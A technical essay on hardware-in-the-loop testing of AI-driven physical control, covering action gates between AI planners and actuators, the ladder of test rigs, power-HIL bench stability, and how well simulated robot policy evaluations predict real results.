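# Hardware-in-the-loop testing of AI-driven control: what it can show about gated physical actions, and what it cannot

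## How an AI output becomes a physical action, and the kinds of test rig

In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, engineers connect a real controller to a computer that simulates, in real time, the machine the controller will later run. The controller reads simulated sensor signals and sends its commands over real wiring, and the simulation responds roughly as the machine would. Car makers test engine and brake controllers this way. Aerospace firms use it for flight controls and jet engine controllers, where an error on the real equipment could destroy an engine or kill a test pilot.

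The plant is the machine or process under control, such as a conveyor, a robot arm, a vehicle or a chemical process. An actuator, such as a motor, a valve or a relay, turns a command into a physical effect. Until recently, the commands came from fixed programs and human operators, but AI systems now propose them too. Language models plan the steps of laboratory experiments, and vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Many designs therefore place a component called a gate between the model and the actuator. The gate checks each proposed command and either passes it on or refuses it. In governed actuation, no AI-proposed command reaches an actuator without passing a gate.

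### From proposal to effect

Suppose a conveyor in a packaging hall has stopped because a carton jammed. A language-model planner reads the sensor values and the alarm list, infers that somebody has removed the carton, and outputs a request to restart the belt. At this point the restart exists only as text. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole design on this distinction. The model's plan is a proposal, and a separate layer of software grants or withholds permission to execute it.

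The gate checks the request, perhaps against the planner's permissions, the age of the sensor readings and a list of machines under maintenance. A request that passes counts as authorized. Release is the moment the gate passes the command on, here to the factory network, which carries it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the line. The PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs in a repeating cycle called a scan, for example every 10 milliseconds, so the restart command has to wait for the next scan. The PLC program may also contain an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks the restart while, say, a guard door is open. If the door is shut, the PLC switches an output, the motor drive applies current and the belt begins to move. Effect is the moment the actuator starts to act on the command.

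The restart is thus proposed, authorized, released and carried out in separate steps, and each step can happen without the next. The gate's software may crash after logging its approval but before sending the command. The network may drop the message. The PLC may receive the command and reject it because of the open door. Even after the PLC has switched its output, a tripped breaker can keep the belt from moving. An engineer who finds an approved restart in the gate's log therefore can't tell from that entry whether the belt moved.

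Builders of recent systems have had to deal with the gap between issuing a command and completing the physical task. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents control many robot arms, a motion command can return as soon as the tool accepts it, while the arm is still moving, so the agent must request the outcome separately. *AutoLab* (2026) describes a remotely accessible laboratory for wireless-network experiments with mobile robots. Its software keeps monitoring after it accepts a command, because a wheel can slip or a camera can detect too few markers. On the real robots in *ASPIRE* (2026), a success message from the control software confirms only the commanded motion, so the agent must judge from physical evidence whether the task is complete.

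Experimenters also use the word "effect" for quite different events. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) examines stale commands, which were right when decided but became wrong before they were carried out because the plant changed. In its trial with a PLC program running in software, the effect was a write to a memory register. No physical output switched, and the paper limits its conclusion to the scan timing of a software PLC.

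What a good record of the decision should hold is the subject of Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16. He writes the gate as a function,

ρ = G(a, s, C, e),

where a is the proposed action, s the estimated state of the world, C the set of constraints in force and e the evidence available at that moment, such as sensor health. The result ρ is one of five decisions: authorize, modify, block, fall back to a safe action, or escalate to a human. The log should keep all of these together with the observations and any fallback action. Or's central claim is that a high probability under the model does not imply authorization. For the conveyor, engineers would still have to add the time at which the PLC output switched and a measurement of belt speed, since the decision record alone cannot establish that anything moved.

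### What a plant adds to a test

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists what a physical task needs before anyone can test it properly: an explicit success criterion, an account of how outcomes vary between trials, a reset procedure, a budget for costly tests, limits on unsafe commands, and a statement of what the agent can observe. Much of this takes no extra work in software testing, but it does in a factory, and the conveyor example shows why.

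The plant keeps moving while the model computes. If the planner needs four seconds to answer, the belt upstream goes on delivering cartons for four seconds, and a technician has time to reach back into the jam. A software test usually hides this, because a test database stays as it was until the program writes to it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) treats latency as a hazard in its own right and expects physical agents to decide within deadlines. Or gives a worked example with a warehouse robot, whose stopping distance is

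d = vτ + v²/(2b) + m,

with speed v, latency τ, braking deceleration b and a safety margin m. At 1.2 m/s, with a latency of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the three terms come to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 m, so the robot needs 0.95 m. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of clearance that the robot can rely on, the gate should not let the command through unchanged. This is a calculation and no robot drove, but it shows what delay costs: every further 0.1 s adds 12 cm.

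Physical effects may also be irreversible. A tester can't undo a crushed carton or a crushed hand the way they would restore a database before rerunning a software test. Qin and colleagues point out that a physical change cannot be cancelled symbolically. The system has to act again to reach a safe state, and that action can also fail.

Sensors also give false readings. Dust on a photoelectric sensor can make a clear belt look blocked, and a sensor that sits slightly too high can miss a flat carton. A silent failure, in Or's usage, occurs when the system authorizes an action that the true state or the available evidence does not support, and continues without an error message. In his warehouse example, a stale map shows free space. The instruction is harmless, the low-level controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid, and only a check on the map's reliability would have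 held the robot back. A simulated plant has an advantage here because the tester knows the true position of every carton and can compare it with the sensor readings.

Actuators lag and saturate. A motor needs time to reach the commanded speed, and once the drive delivers its maximum current, a larger command produces no more torque. Heat and wear also change how an actuator responds, so one successful restart is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

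Finally, the planner is rarely the only one acting on the plant. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an automated laboratory where a technician can resolve a missing vial during an experimental campaign, and an operator can place the platform under maintenance when someone opens the enclosure. A test in which every change comes from the planner misses cases such as a technician pressing the local start button one second before the planner's restart command arrives.

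### The ladder of test rigs

Engineers add real parts in stages, and each stage is named according to which parts are real. The definitions below largely follow *What Is Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL)?*, a page by MathWorks, which sells modelling and test software. These definitions are standard, but they were written with ordinary embedded controllers in mind.

In a model-in-the-loop (MIL) test, both the controller and the plant are models. For the conveyor, these might be a diagram of the restart logic and a few equations for belt speed. The test helps engineers find errors in the logic early. A software-in-the-loop (SIL) test replaces the controller model with the compiled code, still running on a development computer. In a processor-in-the-loop (PIL) test, the code runs on the actual processor or a similar one, which exposes errors from code generation and lets engineers measure execution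 time. The simulated plant in a PIL test does not run in real time, so the simulated belt, unlike a real one, can wait while the processor computes.

A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test connects real control hardware to a plant simulated in real time, using a rig called a bench. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the controller's output changes the simulated plant, which changes what the controller reads next. Because the real PLC receives voltages on its terminals and messages on its network, the test can reveal wiring faults, wrong network settings and missed deadlines. According to MathWorks, MIL and SIL tests cannot accurately replicate these parts of the system.

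The signals on an ordinary bench are weak, typically up to 10 volts. Power hardware-in-the-loop (P-HIL) testing adds amplifiers that raise them to the voltages and currents of the real equipment, so engineers can include a motor drive or an inverter in the test while simulating its load.

Hardware tests without plant feedback do not fit neatly into this sequence. An engineer can feed a real PLC a prepared series of inputs and record its outputs, or switch a real motor on a table a hundred times and measure how long it takes to start. Such a test can characterize the hardware well, but because nothing the controller does changes its next input, the test cannot reveal that the restart itself pushes a second carton into the jam sensor.

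| Test | Controller | Signals between controller and plant | Plant | Does anything physical move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | Simulated | Virtual | Simulated | No |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Real compiled code on a development computer | Virtual | Simulated | No |
| Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) | Real code on the real or a similar processor | Data link to the simulation | Simulated, not in real time | No |
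| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | Real hardware and code | Real low-voltage signals and network | Simulated in real time | Only if the bench includes a real actuator |
| Power hardware-in-the-loop (P-HIL) | Real, with real power equipment | Real, at operating voltage and current | Simulated in real time | Sometimes, for example a motor shaft |
| Hardware without plant feedback | Real controller, real actuator or both | Real, with inputs prepared in advance | Absent | Only if an actuator is connected |
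| Real plant | Real | Real | Real | Yes |

The table has no column for the AI model or the gate because the standard definitions do not cover them. On a bench with a real PLC, the planner may run live, or a script may replay its old outputs. The gate may run on the computer that will host it in the factory or on a laptop. "Tested with hardware in the loop" can describe any of these setups.

Some tests of gates run almost none of the steps between an AI output and a physical action. *AgriSense* (2026), which presents a decision-support system for a virtual greenhouse, reports that a readiness check on incoming sensor data rejected all 52 invalid inputs that the developers had constructed and accepted the single valid one. The paper also reports that the check accepted all 64 inputs with extreme or non-finite values, because it tested only whether data were present, recent and synchronized.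 No robot software module, control interface or actuator ran, but a reader who saw only the 52-out-of-52 result could easily mistake it for a result about a robot.

### Where designers place the gate

A rig tests only the part of the path it contains, so the gate's position determines which rigs can test it. Designers disagree about where the gate should go.

Qin and colleagues put the gate in a governance layer above the robot's own software. Their planner can only request named capabilities, such as grasping an object, and cannot send motor commands. Each capability has a machine-readable description of its preconditions, required permissions, risk level and how to reverse it. The gate checks first whether the capability may run at all, then whether this particular use meets the current rules. It can also alter the request, for example by lowering speed and force in a space shared with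 people. This lets operators change the rules without rewriting the model, and apply different rules in a test hall and on a shop floor. When something goes wrong, engineers can examine the plan, the capability and the rule separately.

*PhyAgentOS* (2026) likewise describes software checks above the robot, which cover joint limits, speed, acceleration, command duration and invalid numbers. Checks on commands cannot detect a stalled process or a broken network connection, because there may be no bad command to catch. The system therefore also uses heartbeats, which are regular signals whose absence triggers a controlled stop. Below these software protections, real robots keep their own limits, watchdog timers and emergency stops.

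Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, propose putting the gate lower, in robot middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs and schedules their work. Their example is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. They start from a failure that separate safeguards would miss. A safety filter checks a steering command and passes it because the resulting path would be stable. But the model has overrun its computing time, so the command arrives late, when it is no longer safe. The filter has no information about the delay, and the scheduler and network have none about steering. Middleware has interfaces to control, computing and communication, so a gate there could block the command based on the combination of steering and delay.

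Lee and colleagues' other argument concerns models that emit a continuous stream of movements and never name a capability. Qin and colleagues concede that their gate may not apply to such models unless someone restructures the system. In ROS 2, every output leaves the application through the same publishing call, so a check there would cover both these models and those that name a capability. But Lee and colleagues' work is a position paper without an experiment. They leave open how long a check can take at a control rate of 1,000 cycles per second before it becomes a bottleneck. They also acknowledge that something below the middleware, such as a network interface that reorders messages, can still defeat a rule enforced in the middleware.

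For the fastest loops neither place will do. Qin and colleagues exclude servo loops that repeat in less than a millisecond, and reflexive collision avoidance, from the scope of their gate. They put the cost of one ROS 2 service call at typically 100 to 500 microseconds. A loop that runs 2,000 times a second has 500 microseconds for everything, so a single call could use up the whole cycle, and a controller that acts on old measurements corrects errors that no longer exist. In such loops the limits belong in the controller itself or in hardware interlocks. One technique is the control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive or zero in every safe state, and the controller may only choose actions for which

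dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The closer the system comes to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Or adds the limitation: the condition does not establish whether the state estimate is valid or whether site policy permits the action.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because different layers hold the information needed for different checks. On the conveyor line, the governance layer can record whether the shift supervisor has approved a restart, the middleware can measure how old the message is, and the PLC has the state of the guard door in the current scan. A sensible design probably checks each fact where the information is most current. The tester's concern is then the unprotected interval, the time after the last check in which a change in the plant goes unnoticed. A gate high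 in the stack has the most information about purpose and policy, but it also leaves the longest unprotected interval if nothing below it checks again.

### A gate tested in simulation only

Qin and colleagues released their paper in April 2026 and later extended it. They ran their evaluation entirely in software, using the robot simulator Gazebo to simulate a UR5e arm on a mobile base. Because the evaluation involved no control hardware, physical network or physical motion, it belongs on the lower rungs of the ladder, closest to a SIL test.

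Qin and colleagues ran 200 trials with each of five random seeds, choosing one of six capabilities and one of four rule sets at random for each trial. Half the trials contained an unauthorized request. In the other half, they injected a violation during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The gate intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorized requests, compared with 59.5% for fixed rules alone. Imitations of two earlier filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard, also intercepted 96.2% because they used the same checks before execution. The gate blocked no legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clean boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false refusals in practice.

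A software rig does this kind of testing well. It can run a thousand cases overnight, and it found 17 unauthorized requests that the rules did not block. The designers can now fix those gaps.

The figures for monitoring during execution are much weaker evidence. The system detected 61.3% of violations, and the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22.2%. But the simulated monitor detected violations with a probability that the experimenters set in advance through a sensitivity parameter, so it did not have to recognize them in noisy force or distance signals. The parameter ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the rule sets and averaged 0.60, so the 61.3% detection rate is close to the value they put in. They acknowledge the concern about circularity and respond by varying the parameter from 0 to 1, which moves detection from 0 to 96.4%. They interpret this as a genuine trade-off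 between missed violations and false alarms, but this test gives no false-alarm rate, so it shows only how missed violations change. The low figure for people entering the work area, 24.8%, also depends on the parameter, because the monitor acts on that signal only where sensitivity exceeds 0.7, which was true of one rule set.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can bypass the gate, and they found no bypass in 240,000 logged decisions. For the proof, they assume that the gate is the only channel to the robot. Somebody would need to check that assumption in the packaging hall, where a technician's laptop, a hand-held control panel or a second controller may be able to write to the same PLC output.

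The same is true of their timing result. The checks before execution took at most 0.72 microseconds in 99% of calls, measured inside a Python program. They estimate that a ROS 2 service call takes 100 to 500 microseconds, so passing the message would take well over a hundred times as long as checking it. They say that engineers must still measure that delay on a real installation.

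## Choosing the claim, the real parts and the simulated plant

Before wiring a PLC to a simulator, the team should write down the claim it hopes to defend afterwards. "The gate refuses a restart if an operator paused the line after the planner decided" is precise enough for an engineer to see that the rig needs the gate, a way to pause the line, and realistic delays between the two. "We validated the restart function on hardware" is too vague, because nobody could name a result that would refute it.

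### Three properties behind the word "safe"

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* distinguishes three properties that people may mean when they call a gate safe. In its design, a planner sends its assumptions along with the command. A restart request, for example, might carry a time limit and two conditions, that the line is in running mode and that the gripper is open. Intent validity means that the time limit and the conditions still hold at the last check. Policy compliance means that every request carries the conditions the operator requires for that kind of action. Physical safety concerns what the machine then does to people and equipment. The paper claims only intent validity in full.

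If the planner leaves the guard door out of its conditions, the gate checks the other two, finds them true and releases the command. The request is valid in the narrow sense, but it breaks the operator's rule. The paper's remedy is a list on the server that maps each type of action to mandatory conditions. The gate adds these to every request, and the planner cannot remove them. Stale commands alone won't test this safeguard, so the tester also needs requests that omit a condition, requests that spell the action "Resume" instead of "RESUME", and attempts to edit the list without the operator's credentials.

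A command can satisfy both properties and still hurt somebody, for example because a worn brake lets the belt run on for 20 cm. The paper leaves torque limits, collision envelopes and certified stops to the safety-rated equipment below the gate, so even a thousand correct refusals by the gate are no evidence about the brake's condition.

### From the claim to the rig

Everything the claim depends on must be in the rig, or in a model that somebody has checked against the real thing. This rule settles most cases, and the table gives the cheapest rig that satisfies it for some common claims.

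| Claim | The claim depends on | Least rig | Still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate refuses out-of-range commands | The gate's code and its limits | SIL, with a prepared list of commands | Whether the limits suit the machine, and whether another route to the PLC exists |
| The gate applies the operator's rules to every request | The gate's code, the real rule list, access rights | SIL with the production rule list | Whether the rules cover the hazards |
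| The gate answers within 5 ms | Processor, memory, other programs running | The gate's own computer under full load | Delay in the network and the PLC |
| The PLC refuses a restart after a pause | The real PLC, its program, the network | HIL | Whether the belt obeys the PLC |
| The motor drive survives a voltage dip | The drive's power electronics | P-HIL | Grid conditions that the bench cannot reproduce |
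| Controller A does the task better than controller B | A plant model that keeps the order of controllers | SIL or HIL, after a comparison with real trials | How often either controller succeeds |
| The arm stops in time | Arm, drive, brake, payload, and the whole delay from sensor to brake | The real arm in an empty cell, with a simulated obstacle | Other payloads, wear, heat |
| Nobody is hurt | People, the workplace, certified safety functions, years of operation | No bench is enough. It takes the real plant, a risk assessment and certified safety functions | Rare events and later changes to the plant |

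A bench would mostly add cost to testing the two claims at the top, because a range check gives the same result on a laptop as in the factory. Testing the 5 ms claim requires the real computer. NVIDIA's *Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Fundamentals*, a training page for robot developers, mentions a model that runs flawlessly in a SIL test but needs more memory than the target hardware has.

Testing the stopping claim requires a real brake, because a simulated one would assume the result being tested. The person in the arm's path can be simulated, since a signal that somebody has entered the cell is enough to start the stop. This keeps real people out of the arm's reach, but it also limits what the test can show about injuries. Nobody is close enough to be hurt, so a record of zero injuries is not evidence that the system prevents them.

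The team must also decide whether to run the AI model live. For a claim about the gate alone, recorded or invented commands are usually better, because engineers can repeat them exactly and include commands that the model rarely produces. A claim about the whole system needs the live model, because its delay varies and it may follow a refusal with a series of slightly different requests.

### Solver, time step and wiring

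The core of a bench is a computer that solves the plant's equations in fixed time steps. IEEE's *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation*, an overview page, gives 0.1 to 1 millisecond as typical for cars and aircraft. Electrical grids need shorter steps. *Stability Analysis of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations for Grid Applications* (2021), from the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, gives 50 microseconds as the most common value and less than one microsecond for simulators built on configurable chips.

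A real-time simulation must meet two conditions. Its time step must be short enough to follow the fastest event that matters, and the computer must finish all its work for a step, including reading inputs and writing outputs, before the next step begins. An offline simulation doesn't have to meet the second condition because it isn't connected to a running PLC, so it can shorten its steps around a sudden event, such as a carton hitting a stop, and take as long as it needs to compute them.

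At 0.5 m/s, the conveyor belt advances 0.5 mm in each 1 ms simulation step, and the simulator completes ten steps during one 10 ms PLC scan. A 1 ms step is fine enough for simulating a photoelectric sensor but far too coarse for the inside of a motor drive that switches its transistors 16,000 times a second, because sixteen switching cycles would fall within each step.

If a step takes longer to calculate than the time it represents, the simulator falls behind real time. Suppose each 1 ms step takes 1.3 ms to calculate. The simulated belt then needs 1.3 seconds for a movement that takes the real belt one second, so the controller has 30% more time to react than it will have in the factory, and the test is too easy. Average calculation times can hide overruns. A solver that usually finishes in 0.4 ms may overrun once in 10,000 steps, or once every ten seconds, possibly just when several cartons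 collide and the equations become harder to solve. Engineers should log every overrun and repeat the affected trials.

Boards between the simulator and the controller turn numbers into electrical signals. When a simulated carton blocks the light beam, a board changes the voltage on the PLC's input terminal. For a rotating shaft, it produces the pulse train of an encoder, the sensor that measures the shaft's angle. The board also reads the PLC's output and passes it to the motor model. Some output modules report a broken wire if no current flows, so engineers connect a resistor where the valve coil would be. The simulation should also include the sensor's delay, noise and dirt. Otherwise the controller receives the carton's true position, which real sensors cannot provide.

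### Camera images and a model that needs time

A learned model that works from camera images needs rendered pictures, and one that works from a laser scanner (lidar) needs simulated distance readings. Engineers can send a rendered picture straight to the model's software, which leaves out the camera and its cable. They can feed it into the camera's data link, which also tests the receiving electronics. Or they can show it on a screen in front of the real camera, which includes the lens and sensor but adds the effects of the screen's refresh rate and brightness. The choice depends on the claim being tested. For example, a claim about camera delay needs at least the real data link.

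*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes a purely simulated example, a digital copy of a tabletop with a cheap six-motor arm. The simulator computes the physics 240 times a second. A robot policy, the learned program that chooses the movements, receives two 640-by-480-pixel images and acts 30 times a second. To run this in real time, the rig would have to render both images, run the policy and send the command within about 33 ms, or let the policy act on an older image.

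Evaluators of language models commonly avoid the problem by pausing the simulated world while the model computes. Hickok did this, and the real robot's arm also held still while the model computed. Most tasks had a limit of 30 seconds of control time. For an agent that combined the language model GPT-6.1 Sol with a learned grasping policy, the median real trial took 197 seconds of wall-clock time, compared with 38 seconds for the grasping policy alone. Objects on a table stay put for three minutes, unlike cartons on a running belt, so success measured this way supports a claim about the agent's choices but does not test its speed. Hickok acknowledges this limitation and proposes real-time limits for agents as a next step.

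A learned model may also behave differently with rendered images than with real ones, because it can react to a shadow or texture that a person would barely notice. Ordinary benches mostly avoid this problem, since a PLC responds the same way to 24 volts from a simulator as from a sensor. Hickok cites a comparison over ten test conditions in which simulated results correlated with real results at 0.90 when the objects and scenes were carefully built, and at 0.51 with a default reconstruction.

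### A bench that is unstable when the circuit is not

Power hardware-in-the-loop testing has a further difficulty. The bench can oscillate even though the circuit it represents is perfectly stable.

In the common voltage-type interface, called the ideal transformer model, the simulator computes the voltage at the point where engineers have cut the circuit in two. An amplifier applies this voltage to the real device, and a sensor measures the resulting current, which the simulator uses in its next step. This measurement is always slightly out of date, and the delay causes problems.

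Take a simulated 12-volt source with internal resistance R_S, connected through the amplifier to a real resistor R_H. At step k the current is V_k / R_H, and the simulator computes the next voltage as

V_(k+1) = 12 − R_S · V_k / R_H.

If e_k is the difference between V_k and the correct voltage, then

e_(k+1) = −(R_S / R_H) · e_k.

With R_S = 2 ohms and R_H = 4 ohms, the correct voltage is 8 volts. If the bench starts one volt too high, at 9, the next values are 7.5, 8.25 and 7.875. The error changes sign and halves at each step. With the resistors swapped, so that R_S = 4 ohms and R_H = 2 ohms, the correct voltage is 4 volts, but starting from 5 the bench produces 2, then 8, then −4. The error doubles each time until the amplifier reaches its limit or shuts down. A real source with these two resistors would stay at 4 volts.

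In alternating-current circuits, impedance Z takes the place of resistance and depends on frequency. The signal that travels once around the loop changes by the factor

G(s) = (Z_S / Z_H) · A(s) · F(s) · e^(−sT),

apart from its sign, where A describes the amplifier, F any filter on the measured current, and T the delay. If the amplifier and filter are ideal, the bench is stable as long as simulated source impedance divided by hardware impedance stays below 1 at every frequency. Checking the resistances alone is not enough. At high frequencies the ratio approaches that of the inductances, so a simulated grid with more inductance than the device makes the bench unstable. For pure resistors a shorter delay is no cure either. The error then doubles more often per second.

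*Stability Analysis of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations for Grid Applications* reports how this worked in a laboratory. The grid was simulated, the amplifier and a 28.6-ohm load were real, and current flowed but nothing moved. By the simple rule, the bench should fail once the simulated resistance exceeds 28.6 ohms. With a switching amplifier, distortion began only at 47 to 50 ohms, because the amplifier responds slowly and damps fast errors. Adding a low-pass filter to the measured current raised the limit to about 75 ohms when the filter suppressed frequencies above 1,000 Hz, and to about 125 ohms when it suppressed those above 500 Hz.

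A faster, linear amplifier cut the loop delay from 590 to 125 microseconds, but without a filter, noise in the measured current set off oscillations and the team could not get a stable simulation. With the 1,000 Hz filter, the calculated critical ratio was 13.1, but the real bench became unstable above 9.1. Calculation is useful for choosing a starting point, but operating close to the calculated limit would be rash.

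A filter does not always keep the test stable. Koralewicz (2023), in slides from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, shows a similar test with a real load bank and a 350 Hz filter. The bench was stable when the hardware resistance equalled or exceeded the simulated resistance, but oscillated at 370 Hz when the hardware resistance was half the simulated value. The Erlangen bench tolerated a ratio above 4 with its 500 Hz filter, so the cut-off frequency alone is a poor guide to stability. The amplifier and the delay also matter.

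Every remedy reduces accuracy or takes extra work. In the Erlangen experiment, the 590-microsecond delay shifted the current relative to the voltage, and the simulator registered a power factor of 0.986 for a load whose true value was 1. Filters add to this shift. Engineers can also put an extra impedance in series with the device, but Zhang objects in a thesis summary from Graz University of Technology that this changes the equipment under test. Zhang instead lowers the impedance on the simulated side and compensates for the change in software.

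The problem is worst for weak grids, which have a high source impedance and are often the interesting case for a new inverter. *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (2025) compared interfaces at different short-circuit ratios, a measure of grid strength. The usual interface lost accuracy at a ratio of 2 and was unstable at 1 and 0.1. An interface optimized for a ratio of 1 remained stable from 0.1 to 200.

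Numerical methods can also cause oscillations. Braun, Früh and colleagues (2026) trace one kind to the way simulators integrate the equations for inductances. The resulting voltage peaks can endanger the device, so the researchers add a simulated damping resistor to suppress them.

All this can lead engineers to misread the results of a test of AI-driven control. If the bench starts to oscillate and the motor drive trips, the log shows an AI command followed by a stopped motor, so the command can look like the cause. Engineers should therefore first run the bench with simple, fixed commands over the whole planned range, because a bench that is stable at one working point may be unstable at another. The Erlangen bench ran stably with a household load but became unstable when the team switched on a solar inverter, and they had to add a filter to stabilize it.

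Power engineers now have a common reference for these questions, IEEE 2004-2025, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025. It is a recommended practice for HIL tests of electric power equipment and its controls, and it includes methods for assessing stability, accuracy and sensitivity. Adewole, Alam and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, intend it to be used alongside any specific testing standard that applies. A supplier who cites it has described how the tests were run, but the buyer still has to ask which requirement the device met. On 31 July 2026 BSI published a narrower document, *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation test of power system stability control system* (2026), the British edition of an international technical specification.

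### Checking the bench against the plant

A stable bench that meets every deadline can still simulate the conveyor inaccurately, so it makes sense to check individual parts first. In Hickok's comparison, the simulated plastic bin was much heavier than the real one. In simulation, the robot could often bump into the bin and still succeed, but the real bin slid and the trial failed. Weighing the real bin could have revealed the difference before the first trial.

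Next, engineers replay a recorded series of commands on both the plant and the bench and compare the belt's speed over time. The recording should be one that nobody used to tune the model. The useful figures are the largest gap between the two speed curves, any time shift between them, and the difference in the belt's final position. The acceptable error depends on the claim. Suppose the belt must stop within 0.50 m. If the bench predicts 0.30 m, an error of 0.05 m hardly matters, but if it predicts 0.47 m, the same error could mean the real belt misses the limit.

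The controller's feedback should stay off during this replay because it hides errors in the model. If the model's friction is wrong, a speed controller compensates for it, so the simulated and real speeds may match even though the simulated motor draws half the real current. The replay must be short for plants that drift away without control, such as a hovering drone.

After that, the team lets the controller run freely on both sides from matching starting states. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a practical way to match these states. Software lays the simulated objects over the live camera picture, and a person moves the real objects until they coincide. The comparison should also cover the gate's decisions. A command that the gate refused on the bench but released on the plant is the dangerous kind of disagreement,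 so testers should count it separately from the reverse.

If the bench serves to choose between controllers, the order in which it ranks them matters most. Three measures are common. Spearman's ρ compares the two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Pearson's r measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes account of how much a wrong order would cost. For policies i and j with real success rates R_i and R_j, set

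v(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulation reverses their order, and 0 otherwise.

MMRV is the largest v for each policy, averaged over all policies. If two policies succeed on the robot in 60% and 50% of trials and the simulation reverses their ranking, MMRV is 0.10.

ρ, r and MMRV don't measure how close the simulated success rates are to the real ones. If the real rates are 100, 60 and 20% and the simulator gives 50, 30 and 10%, then ρ and r are both 1 and MMRV is 0, although every simulated rate is half the real one.

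### How well simulated robots have predicted real ones

Robot researchers have done this comparison often enough to give an idea of what to expect. They run a policy once in a complete simulation and once on a complete physical robot, so their results bear on the simulated plant and the rendered images, although the studies are not HIL tests.

The line of work for robot manipulation largely starts with *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced the MMRV measure and SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tests. It reported strong agreement between simulated and real results, including how policies coped with changed surroundings. According to a footnote, operators ended the real drawer tests of one policy after two trials because they feared for the robot. More dangerous policies will therefore have less real data to check their simulations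 against.

Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025), which presents a system for testing real robots with little human help, ran 50 trials per policy and task. SIMPLER's results sometimes matched the real robot's well, for instance at opening a drawer, but the closeness of the match depended on the policy. The largest re-test, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), covers five vision-language-action policies and nine tabletop tasks on one type of real robot setup, with 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated trials. Average ρ was 0.40 for SIMPLER, compared with 0.575 and 0.70 for two other simulated test suites, VLA-Arena and REALM.

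The averages hide large differences between conditions. When the experimenters reworded the instructions, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-robot tests. When they changed the lighting or blurred the images, ρ fell to 0. For SIMPLER, ρ was 0.7 with changed images and 0.2 with reworded instructions. Each policy had only five attempts on the real robot per task and condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Still, checking a simulator under one kind of disturbance gives a team little reason to trust it under another.

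The simulators also differed in which disturbances hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by a changed layout. In VLA-Arena, a changed layout hurt it most by far, so testers who relied on that simulator would probably focus on the wrong hazard.

In the same study, brief extra training on simulated data partly fixed the problem, raising average ρ in REALM from 0.70 to 0.875, though too much of this training may only teach a policy fixed movements. Testers who use this method have to make sure that the robot will run the retrained version, because otherwise the bench has tested a different controller.

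Newer simulators copy a particular room and its objects, and they usually rank policies in the right order. Hickok ran five policies on 45 matched layouts, once in simulation and once on the real arm, for 225 real trials. The policies ranked the same in both, but the simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. One policy succeeded in 56% of simulated trials and 24% of real ones. With so few policies and layouts, the 95% interval for mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) runs from 0 to 0.169, so the matching rankings are encouraging but weak evidence.

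*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulation correctly showed which policy was better in eight of them, but its success rates were off by an average of about 31 percentage points. *DREAM* (2026), with three policies and two tasks, preserved the comparison between policies but gave success rates that were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes successfully in every real trial had a 34% success rate in simulation. *GSWorld* (2025), which rebuilt its scenes from photographs, also gave success rates that were too low.

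| Study | Compared in simulation and on the robot | Order of policies | Simulated minus real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5 policies, 45 layouts | Same | +9 to +31 points |
| *YUBI-Real2Sim* | 2 policies, 9 combinations of scene and task | Right in 8 of 9 | Average error of 31 points |
| *DREAM* | 3 policies, 2 tasks | Preserved | −7 to −14 points, with one tie |
| *SimFoundry*, dish and marker tasks | 3 policies, 2 tasks | No reversals | −32 to −66 points |
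| *GSWorld* | 2 policies, 4 tasks | Same on 3 tasks, tied on the robot in the fourth | −6 to −20 points |

Simulated success can be higher or lower than real success, and nobody can know which before running real trials on the setup in question. Hickok advises reading simulated success as an upper bound on real success. That fits Hickok's own simulation, but in the lower three rows of the table, real success was higher than simulated success.

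Real and simulated trials can also have similar overall success rates but differ case by case. Depending on the policy, Hickok's paired trials had the same outcome 56 to 91% of the time. Of the 67 pairs that disagreed, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy whose behavior differed even when its success rates were close. It put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try and the simulated one needed several attempts. The correlation for this policy was 0.96 across ordinary tasks. It fell to 0.74 when the experimenters added three precision tasks, where a failed attempt is harder to repair. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have missed the repeated attempts, which might damage the product on a real line.

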